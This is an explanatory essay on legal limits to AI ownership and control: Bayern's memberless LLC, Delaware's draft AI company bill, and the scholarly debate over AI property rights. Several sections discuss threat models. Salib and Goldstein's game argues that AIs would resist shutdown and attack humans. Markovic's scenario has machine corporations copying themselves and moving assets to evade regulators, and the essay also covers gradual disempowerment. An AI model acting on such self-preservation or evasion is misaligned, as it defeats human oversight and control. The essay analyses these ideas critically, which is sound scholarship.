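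Catanzaro's *Algorithmic Dead Hands* (2024) applies the argument to large language models trained on data about the dead founder. Such a system could answer questions that the founder never considered, so the founder's control would no longer depend on what the deed said. Catanzaro warns that this could lead to property that nobody can sell and to extreme concentrations of wealth. The reformers who weakened the perpetuities rule did not foresee this, and he wants legislatures to reconsider the strict old limits.

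Using software does not by itself remove human discretion, because the trustee is still the legal owner and a court can still order a change. Brown argues in the journal *Trusts & Trustees* that an AI system cannot be a trustee, because the role requires human judgement, and that it should have only operational tasks.

The danger is greater if the trust deed also weakens the human trustee. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* describes an arrangement that it treats as lawful in several jurisdictions. The beneficiaries of a perpetual trust receive no information about it, and an outside director with power over the investments leaves the decisions to an AI platform. The director owes the beneficiaries no duty of loyalty, and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions. If the software makes a serious mistake, the beneficiaries may not find out, and they would struggle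 to hold anyone responsible.

These are scenarios, and none of the three works documents a trust that already operates this way. But they show a gap in the defence of repeal, because powers to change a trust help only if someone is able and willing to use them. Under the perpetuities rule, software could still run a trust for a century, but the property would have identifiable owners who could end the arrangement afterwards.

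### Purpose trusts that control companies

A trust for a purpose has no beneficiaries who could end it. The common law generally refused to enforce such a trust unless the purpose was charitable, with a few exceptions such as the care of an animal or a grave. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the main reason was practical, because somebody with a legal claim had to watch the trustees. Modern laws provide other ways to watch them, often by naming an enforcer. These laws permit trusts for pets, frozen human remains and many other non-charitable purposes. Crawford thinks they would probably also permit a trust to maintain an AI companion for ever.

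A purpose trust can also control a company while owning almost none of its wealth. The AI company Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose directors but gives them no significant claim on profits. They must use their powers to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

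The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, although its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended.

A perpetuities rule based on vesting does not suit a trust like Anthropic's, because there is no uncertain future owner to identify. A payout rule would have little effect either, since the trust has almost no income. The practical limits are amendment and enforcement. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the terms without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust explained that the company and some long-term shareholders could sue to enforce it. These provisions keep the trustees accountable, but they also let investors weaken a body meant to restrain them.

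## What the law lets an AI system own or run, 2014 to 2026

Abbeys, corporations and foundations could accumulate property because the law let them own it. The law treats an AI system as an object, so it cannot own a building, a bank balance or a share. Money it earns generally belongs to the person or company running it. But software can make the decisions for a company that owns all these things, and since 2014 legal scholars have argued about whether it could do so with no humans left in the company.

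### Managing without owning

In 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected two patent applications by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The court held that only a human being can be an inventor under British patent law.

American law lets software do business on someone else's behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviews it. The parties are the people or companies that use the programs.

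Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes how an AI agent called Luna decides on the shop's stock, prices and daily operations, hires its employees and posts monthly updates on its blog. (An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions.) Luna does not legally own the goods or employ the people it hires, because only a person or company can do either.

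Anyone or anything with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. Software with such a key therefore controls the money in practice, although the law does not recognise it as the owner.

### Bayern's company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to make this control legally secure. An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American business form whose owners are called members. Like shareholders, members are not normally liable for the company's debts. They can write most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement.

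Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives the company some money or other property.
3. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and that keeps the company in existence if it has no members.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

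The LLC is still a legal person and owns the property. The software owns nothing, but the operating agreement binds the company to the software's decisions, and no member remains who could change that agreement. Nobody is entitled to a share of the profits, so the company can reinvest everything it earns after costs and taxes.

The third step is the hardest to defend. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act lets an operating agreement change most of its rules, and the 90-day rule is not among the listed exceptions. Bayern therefore argued that a founder could use the agreement to override it.

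He also suggested using two LLCs to get around the 90-day rule. The founder makes each LLC the only member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each LLC still has a member, so the rule never applies, but no human owns either one.

### Whether a court would accept it

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading. He doubted that judges would interpret these laws so literally, since the legislators who wrote them were not trying to give software its own companies. A rule that lets a company survive for a while without members seems meant for companies that will gain a new one.

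The wording of some state laws supports him. In Delaware, an LLC without members can continue if the last member's representative agrees within 90 days to continue it and to admit a new member. The operating agreement can set a different period, but that doesn't clearly mean it can remove the deadline altogether.

A court could also dissolve the company later if asked, but under the uniform act the request would usually come from a member, and Bayern's company has none. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to cancel an LLC that has abused its legal powers, and states can dissolve companies that fail to pay their fees or file their reports. Officials would have little reason to use these powers if the software paid the fees and obeyed the law.

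Banks are another obstacle, because since 2018 federal rules have required them to identify a human who controls or manages a company before opening an account for it. The founder might have to hire a nominee, who could be tempted to take the money.

Scherer's objection to a company with no members is more convincing than the case for allowing one. His objection is weaker against two companies that own each other, because each has a member, as the statute requires. No court is known to have approved either arrangement.

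A founder who wants software to run a business does not need to take this risk, because the founder can remain the only member and follow the software's advice. The main difference from Bayern's arrangement is that the founder can still overrule the software or close the company. When the founder dies, the heirs inherit the ownership interest and may want to use the money differently. Bayern's arrangement matters because it would let the software keep running the business after the founder's death without the heirs stepping in.

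### Two responses to the same gap

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that algorithms could lawfully control companies and most other kinds of legal entity in most countries, with no human controller. He expected these entities to do best in crime, terrorism and other harmful activities, where having no human controller is the greatest advantage. A company would give an algorithm an identity, so that it could trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that it was software.

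LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this. A company can move its legal home quickly, and American states often do not know who controls the companies they charter. States also compete for charters, as they have since New Jersey began selling lenient terms in the late nineteenth century, so a strict state would mostly lose business to others.

In 2021 Congress tried to address the secrecy by requiring most small companies to report their human owners and controllers to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so this part of LoPucki's warning still applies. His prediction about crime is harder to assess because it concerned software that did not exist in 2018, and the best-known AI-managed business of 2026, a shop, offers little evidence either way.

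Daniel Gervais and John Nay drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*. "Interspecific" refers to a legal system whose subjects include more than one species, with AI counted as a new one. They argued that the law was readier for this than many people thought. In their view, giving an AI system a legal form would give injured people something to sue, and developers could train AI systems to follow the law.

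### States that deny AI personhood

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho's statute provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". North Dakota excludes AI from its general legal definition of a person. Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. The Idaho and Utah lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals as about software.

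These laws deny AI personhood, which prevents it from owning property even without a separate prohibition, because only a legal person can hold title. They do not expressly stop an AI from running a company. In Bayern's arrangement the LLC is the legal person, and it would remain one in Idaho even if it followed software's instructions. A judge might still treat the ban on AI personhood as a sign that the legislature would not want such a company.

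Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, so an AI cannot sit on a corporate board there. An LLC does not need a board, which is one reason Bayern chose LLCs.

Ohio's pending House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and would make the humans and companies behind an AI responsible for the harm it causes. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends in December 2026. Kentucky legislators have also proposed to deny AI personhood.

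Even Ohio's bill might not cover every company that does business there. American courts normally decide who may manage a company under the law of the state where it was formed. If another state allowed AI managers, Ohio might have to accept AI-managed companies formed in that state or find a lawful reason to keep them out.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may become that other state. Governor Matt Meyer launched a programme to test AI in fields including corporate governance, health care and financial services, according to Delaware News. The programme is a regulatory sandbox, in which businesses can try something new under supervision while officials relax some of the usual rules. A state committee then drafted a bill to create a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

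The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in its draft of 2 June 2026, sets up the sandbox in one part and provides a complete company law for AICs in the other.

An AIC would be a legal person with a single member, either a human or a Delaware company, partnership or statutory trust. But only Delaware entities could apply to the sandbox, so for now a human founder would have to form a company first. The member would receive the profits and could change the AI agent or close the AIC at any time.

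The AI agent would be the manager and run the business without routine human supervision. It would have to keep a signed record of everything it did. If an AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and find a new agent within 30 days. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company."

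The draft closes the gap that Bayern found. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this rule. Membership ends when a human member dies or a corporate member dissolves. One AIC cannot be the member of another. However, the draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that serves as another AIC's member. It also does not require a human to own a company that serves as the member, although the sandbox application must name a human contact.

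#### Capital and liability

The member would have to put in enough cash or similar assets to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The Delaware Secretary of State would set a minimum amount, which the draft leaves blank. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and the AIC owes $400,000. The AIC would need total assets of more than $500,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or its equivalent. It would also need to have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time.

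In return, the member would not normally be liable for what the AIC did. The member would lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. If the AIC lacked adequate capital when the harm occurred, the member would also lose protection against claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument.

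The draft is unclear about how much of a large loss the member must cover. Suppose a court orders the same AIC to pay $5 million. The member is not personally liable for that debt, but it must keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty could make the member pay most of a debt for which it is not liable. Courts would have to decide which rule prevailed.

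Another clause deals with the difficulty of proving what software knew or intended. The law would presume that an AIC knew any fact its agent possessed or could work out, and that the agent intended its own acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A company accused of deceiving a customer therefore couldn't simply reply that software has no intentions.

#### The test

A committee of ten voting members would decide which applicants could join. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two members. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would also have seats. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and nobody could appeal.

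Applicants could ask for exemptions from Delaware laws, rules or licences, but the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. Criminal law, consumer protection law and ordinary liability for damages would still apply. Each participant would have up to 24 months to complete its test, and the programme would last 30 months.

Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose:

- the participant's name, contact details and registration number
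- the protection from liability that the law gives the participant and the AIC
- that Delaware does not endorse the product or service
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner
- how to complain to the state
- that the other party, by going ahead, accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only place to settle a dispute

The draft lets participants test their products only with these other parties. It defines the parties as entities, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. On this reading, an AIC could sell to a restaurant chain but not to an individual walk-in customer, so nobody could run Andon Market as an AIC.

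### A minimum and no maximum

The draft does not cap an AIC's assets or growth, or the number of AICs. The table compares the draft's terms with the six kinds of limit that lawmakers have placed on earlier non-human owners.

| Kind of limit | Terms in the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| What it may hold | No type of property is off limits |
| Duration | Perpetual, but each test lasts at most 24 months and the Act expires after 36 |
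| Purpose | Any lawful purpose except banking, as stated in a public certificate |
| Size | A minimum of capital, but no maximum |
| Control | One member, which cannot be another AIC |
| Retained income | No required payout, and an annual tax of $1,000 whatever the AIC's size |

Early American charters often combined a stated purpose with a cap on capital. Delaware's drafters kept the stated purpose but replaced the cap with a minimum, because they worried that an AIC might be too poor to pay the people it harmed. For the same reason, an AIC could not pay its member if the payment would leave it short of capital. It could retain profits for as long as it existed.

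The annual tax would not slow an AIC's growth, because it would take only 0.1% a year from an AIC with $1 million and 0.0001% from one with $1 billion.

The most substantial permanent limit is an AIC's stated purpose. If an AIC acted outside it, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC, though the court could choose a milder remedy. This resembles the nineteenth-century suits that made a corporation show its authority, except that creditors could also sue an AIC in this way. But the AIC's member could change the stated purpose at any time by filing an amendment. During the test, an AIC would also have to stay within the application the committee had approved, and its member could not change the application alone.

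The committee could attach conditions to each approval, so it could set a cap for a particular AIC. It would also have to approve every new product or service separately, which would slow down anyone who wanted thousands of AICs. The official running the sandbox could suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve on broad grounds, including harm to the interests of the state. These powers and the 24-month deadline make it very unlikely that an AIC could become dominant during the programme.

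The committee, its conditions and the deadline belong to the sandbox, which is temporary. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that if the tests go well, "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox". If the legislature made only the company law permanent, all three limits would disappear. An AIC would then be a perpetual entity with no maximum size, and human members or perpetual companies could form one directly. The draft would still let the legislature change the law later for every existing AIC.

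### The case for the AIC

Supporters of the AIC expect companies run by AI to appear even if the law bans them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would probably fail and these companies would move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court could reach. An AIC, by contrast, would have a name, a registered address, money set aside for claims and a log of its actions. They add that earlier business forms, including the modern corporation, were controversial before they became common.

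At the same June meeting, committee chair Patrick Callahan said that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He argued that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents made mistakes, and that this was a problem for the people on the other side of their deals.

The argument about accountability is stronger than the one about activity moving offshore. Someone harmed by an agent whose operator they can't identify would be better off with a registered company to sue that has money in the bank. But joining the sandbox would be voluntary, so an operator who wanted to hide from the courts would have no reason to apply. Any operator who did apply would already be a registered Delaware business that people could sue. Its main benefit from joining would be protection from liability, which Zeberkiewicz described as the incentive to take part.

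Delaware also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware reports that companies registered there pay more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

John Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who wrote the plan, both have a stake in it. Nay, who also co-wrote the *Science* essay, runs Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software. He and Patibanda-Sanchez write that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and that Nay's firm helped to design it. These interests are a good reason to want independent evidence about the results, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

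### Liability, secrecy and Congress

Much of that evidence would be secret. Applications, test reports and other records that participants gave the state would be exempt from Delaware's public records law, an exemption Quinn identifies as the plan's big transparency question. The public could see each AIC's certificate, which would list its name, member and purpose. The application, in which a business must describe the risks to its customers and the public, would be confidential, though officials could share it with other government agencies.

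The committee could publish reports during the programme, but it would only have to publish a final one, within six months of the last test. If the programme began six months after the bill became law, the latest date the draft allows, its 30 months would end on the day the Act expired, and the final report might not be due for another six months. Legislators might then have to decide whether to extend the Act before they had the "full record" that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise them.

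On 26 October 2026 James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer about Delaware's plan. He asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he announced an investigation into the plan's "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

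TechSpot also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the protection from liability looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough. Whether it is too generous depends partly on the minimum capital the Secretary of State chooses. If the minimum is low and courts do not make members cover later losses, an AIC's member could keep the profits of a risky business and leave the people it harmed without compensation for most of the damage. A high minimum would protect those people better but would favour large companies that could afford to set the money aside.

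As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft bill in Delaware's legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

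## The proposal to give AI systems property rights, 2021 to 2026

Delaware's draft bill would let an AI agent run a company, but the company would own the property and its human or corporate member would receive the profits. Some scholars propose going further and giving AI systems property rights, meaning the power to own assets and make contracts in their own names. They argue that an AI with something to lose would be less likely to attack people. Critics answer that such an owner could copy itself, grow rich and displace people without breaking any law.

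### Owners that can copy themselves

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warned that rules designed for human beings could give digital minds most of the world's resources and influence, because digital minds could multiply much faster than people. Raising a child takes about twenty years, but a digital mind could be copied as fast as somebody could supply the computers. If every mind had an equal vote or an equal share of public money, for example, the group that made the most copies would get nearly all the votes or money.

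"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) does not conclude that humans should keep all resources. One division it considers would give digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%, since in a vastly richer economy even that share could support people very well.

Ordinary property law could produce a similar concentration without any votes or public money. Suppose the hardware for one copy of an AI system costs $50,000, and the copy earns $25,000 a year after paying for electricity. If every copy spends its earnings on more hardware, the number of copies grows by half each year, and one copy becomes about 58 in ten years. This pace could not last, because the copies would eventually compete with one another and push down their own earnings. A human worker can put her savings into shares or a house, but she cannot buy a copy of herself that also earns a wage.

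### Why Salib and Goldstein expect a conflict

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make the fullest case for AI property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in June 2026. Their aim is to protect humans, so their argument does not depend on whether an AI is conscious or can suffer. It concerns AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically, and are powerful enough that people could not be sure of controlling them.

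Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If the AI's goals overlap 40% with the developer's, and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the developer gains by switching the AI off. The AI could not pursue its goals once switched off, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the developer, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each can either attack the other, by trying to disable it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

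| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing if they don't. If humans do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 if they don't. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

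The model depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. It assumes that a successful attacker gains resources the loser would have used, and that attacking is better than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein accept that different assumptions would produce a different game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. A company could keep an old model while giving almost all its computers to a newer one. The right would also benefit AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to violate it.

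It would also work only in some versions of the game. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and the arrangement breaks down if humans are left with less than 3,000. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 to humans, they can give up 1,500 to keep the AIs obedient and still have 3,500. If it is worth 3,999, giving up more than 1,000 leaves them with less than 3,000.

### How trade could make peace pay

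A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes.

Without enforceable contracts, even a simple sale is a prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who already has the goods does better by not paying, and a seller who already has the money does better by not delivering. Expecting this, neither side bothers to trade. If the law lets the victim sue, cheating no longer pays. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, the payoffs to the buyer and the seller change like this:

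| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Only the seller keeps it | 5 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Only the buyer keeps it | 0 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
| Neither keeps it | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

To trade in this way, AIs would need three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property so that nobody could take their earnings, and to sue people who damaged them or their belongings.

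A single sale earns each side only 3, while a successful attack earns 5,000. But an attack ends the game, and sales can continue. After 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have earned from a successful attack. This works only if neither side knows which sale will be the last, because otherwise each would plan to attack just before the end.

Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither group could easily do without the other, which may not be true of AIs and humans.

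The arithmetic is also sensitive to discounting, the practice of valuing future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and say that including it would generally just require more sales. But if each sale is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000, the same as the model's prize for attacking. That is a discount of about 3% a year with one sale a week, or about 20% with one sale a day. So in this version of the model, peace is better than attacking only if trade is frequent or both sides are patient. The model also keeps the prize fixed, although a world made richer by trade would contain more to seize.

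War remains possible even when trade would bring greater benefits, because a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights before AIs are dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

### Whether AIs would still need people

All this assumes that humans have something to sell. AIs could buy land or computers from people for a while, but that trade would end once the AIs had what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work.

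Salib and Goldstein think human work could remain valuable even if AIs became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

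Alice is short of time, but an AI could copy itself, so it would be short of something else. Whether it would hire a human depends on what that is. Suppose its scarcest resource is advanced AI chips and a server needs repair. A human can fix the server without using any of those chips, while an AI would have to take chips away from more valuable work, so the AI will hire the human.

If energy is the scarcest resource, the AI will not hire people for a repair, because they need energy for food, heating and transport, and the AI could do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument then fails, and that the AI's strongest incentive would be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. But they also name chips and energy as the two most likely constraints,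 so the failure is not a remote possibility.

Comparative advantage also does not determine how much the work would pay. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might pay people well to look after their chips, but the pay would depend partly on how many of the world's workers competed for those jobs.

### What happens when an AI owner grows rich

Property rights would let AIs accumulate wealth, which they might eventually use to overpower humans. Salib and Goldstein call this a serious concern and respond by dividing AIs into three groups according to how powerful they are.

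Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, so giving it rights makes little difference to the danger. Salib and Goldstein put today's systems in this group. A high-power AI could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trading with people, so rights would not restrain it. Rights matter for a moderate-power AI, which might win or lose a war against humans and still gains from trade with them.

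In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% on average from the war. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40% is therefore better for both.

By the same reasoning, a peaceful division of resources could be very unequal. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning a war, they could expect to end up with 72% of all resources, and humans could expect 8%. Peace would still be better for both sides, but the AIs would have no reason to accept less than 72%.

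Salib and Goldstein think rights would increase the danger only if three conditions all held:

- The AI has moderate power when it receives the rights.
- It can use them to increase its power significantly.
- Its power grows so much that it no longer fears a war or gains from trade.

In that case, rights would delay a war that humans might have won until they were certain to lose it. Salib and Goldstein still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderate-power AI without rights is practically certain to attack. If people could often control such an AI by other means, the case for taking this risk would be much weaker.

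#### Duties, penalties and withheld rights

To prevent AIs from becoming very powerful, the proposal would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it could not invest in weapons or political influence. The law might also stop it from improving at certain tasks that humans still do more efficiently. Like a public company, it would have to give information to regulators. It might also have to record what it used its computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

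Ordinary damages would not enforce these duties, because an AI that secretly bought weapons might harm nobody at first. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far the breach had moved the AI towards uncontrollable power. Courts could also bar an AI from certain kinds of business, as they can disbar a dishonest lawyer. The penalties would often seem severe for the offence, but if they were too severe, AIs could not trade profitably and would have less reason to keep the peace.

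Salib and Goldstein would give AIs no right to improve themselves, no general right to privacy and no right to copy themselves without oversight. The limit on copying responds to the problem that Shulman and Bostrom described. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, but they point out that immigrants without citizenship and foreign companies can usually rely on their contracts even though they cannot vote.

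None of these duties limits how much an AI may own, so an AI that obeyed them all could lawfully acquire half the economy. The ban on buying political influence would also be hard to apply to an owner of that size, because politicians listen to a region's largest employer whether or not it pays them.

### Whether AI owners would protect human property

Guive Assadi makes a different argument for the same rights in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last edited in January 2026. He thinks human property could be safe even after human work had lost all its value, because AIs would own property too and would not want to set a precedent for taking it.

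He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that nobody else would then feel their property was safe, so people would stop working and investing. He cites the economic collapse in Russia after 1918, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took peasants' crops. If a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it might be robbed next.

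Assadi also expects property rights to give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover the cost of training it only if the AI wanted to pay the company back.

He accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes powerful enough to need nobody else. He puts the chance of an explosive, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%. The argument could also fail if AIs became so good at coordinating that they no longer needed property rules, or if they agreed to respect only one another's property.

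Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could well take what humans own and still trust one another. They discuss this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that when a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours do not conclude that he will rob them next. AIs might check one another's honesty by inspecting one another's minds, or build a new AI that they all trusted to represent them. Humans could not safely join such an arrangement, because they could not tell an honest design from a trick.

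Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of a superhuman economy to a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. They cannot say when the human residents would take over, but they are confident the arrangement would not last.

Assadi replies in his essay that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI could not easily prove its honesty by sharing its weights. He adds that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI, and that large differences in ability do not always lead to theft. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not rob him. This last example is weak because Amazon and the man both live under a government stronger than either, and a group of AIs able to rob humanity might not.

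The history of church land gives some support to each side. After Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, people still bought it from the crown and expected to keep it. The confiscation did not destroy confidence in property, perhaps because other owners could see that they were in a different position from the monasteries. AIs that took human property could just as easily distinguish themselves from humans. In Mexico, however, many Indigenous villages also lost their land under a law aimed mainly at the church, and Assadi expects AIs to fear that confiscation would spread in this way.

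Assadi thinks theft is more likely if a powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly, and less likely if many different AIs gradually join organisations alongside humans. His argument is much stronger in the gradual case, because AIs and humans would then have years of shared contracts and common institutions to lose.

### Losing influence without losing property

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies and governments even if the transition to AI is slow. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI businesses would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do today.

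They expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. People with less economic power have less political influence, and the resulting laws may reduce their economic power further. Together, these steps could leave humanity permanently without control, even if no AI rebels or steals anything and each step is legal and seems sensible to the people who take it.

Secure property rights would not prevent this. Suppose AIs own 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 7% a year after costs, while humans increase theirs by 2%. After a century, humans would be about seven times as rich as before, but AIs would own about 55% of the world's wealth. After 150 years they would own about 93%. Assadi's argument would then also favour the AIs, because the rules that protected humans' small share would protect the rest of the world's wealth too.

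These growth rates are only an illustration, and competition or taxes could reduce the AIs' return. Kulveit and colleagues' concern does not depend on AI property rights, since AI could make most workers unnecessary while still belonging to human shareholders. The rights would change who kept the gains. Unlike human shareholders, an AI owner might never spend its money, die or divide its estate.

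### The Rights Monster

*The Rights Monster*, a working paper by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre dated November 2026, opposes nearly all rights for AI. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for humans to remain in control of AI. The paper considers two reasons for treating an AI as a person.

One argument for giving AI systems property rights is that an AI deserves rights for its own sake, as a human being does. Hoel and Aguirre argue that this requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can have good and bad experiences. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, a system that runs as a swarm of copies would not have the kind of consciousness required.

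The other reason is convenience, which is why the law treats companies as persons. Hoel and Aguirre think treating AI systems as persons for this reason would be disastrous, because an AI could use almost any right it received to argue for more. They call the result a "rights monster" that would take power away from humans.

#### Machine corporations

They are especially worried about companies run entirely by AI, which they call machine corporations. State bans on AI personhood would not stop such companies, any more than they would stop Bayern's company with no members. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that an AI running a company would inherit all the rights companies have won over the centuries. In the United States, these include spending money to influence elections, one of the activities Salib and Goldstein would forbid.

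*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of machine corporations do business in the United States or Europe while registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organisations run through software. When a regulator takes action against one, the group files lawsuits, moves whatever assets the regulator could reach to related companies and creates new companies to hold them.

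A human manager who breaks the law risks prison as well as a fine. A machine corporation risks only a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove what it intended, because the evidence might be spread over millions of records of the AI's reasoning, some of which people cannot read.

#### A human in control

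Hoel and Aguirre want every company operating in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. They would also register AI agents under a human supervisor's name, ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make the developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. International rules against money laundering could cut machine corporations off from banks.

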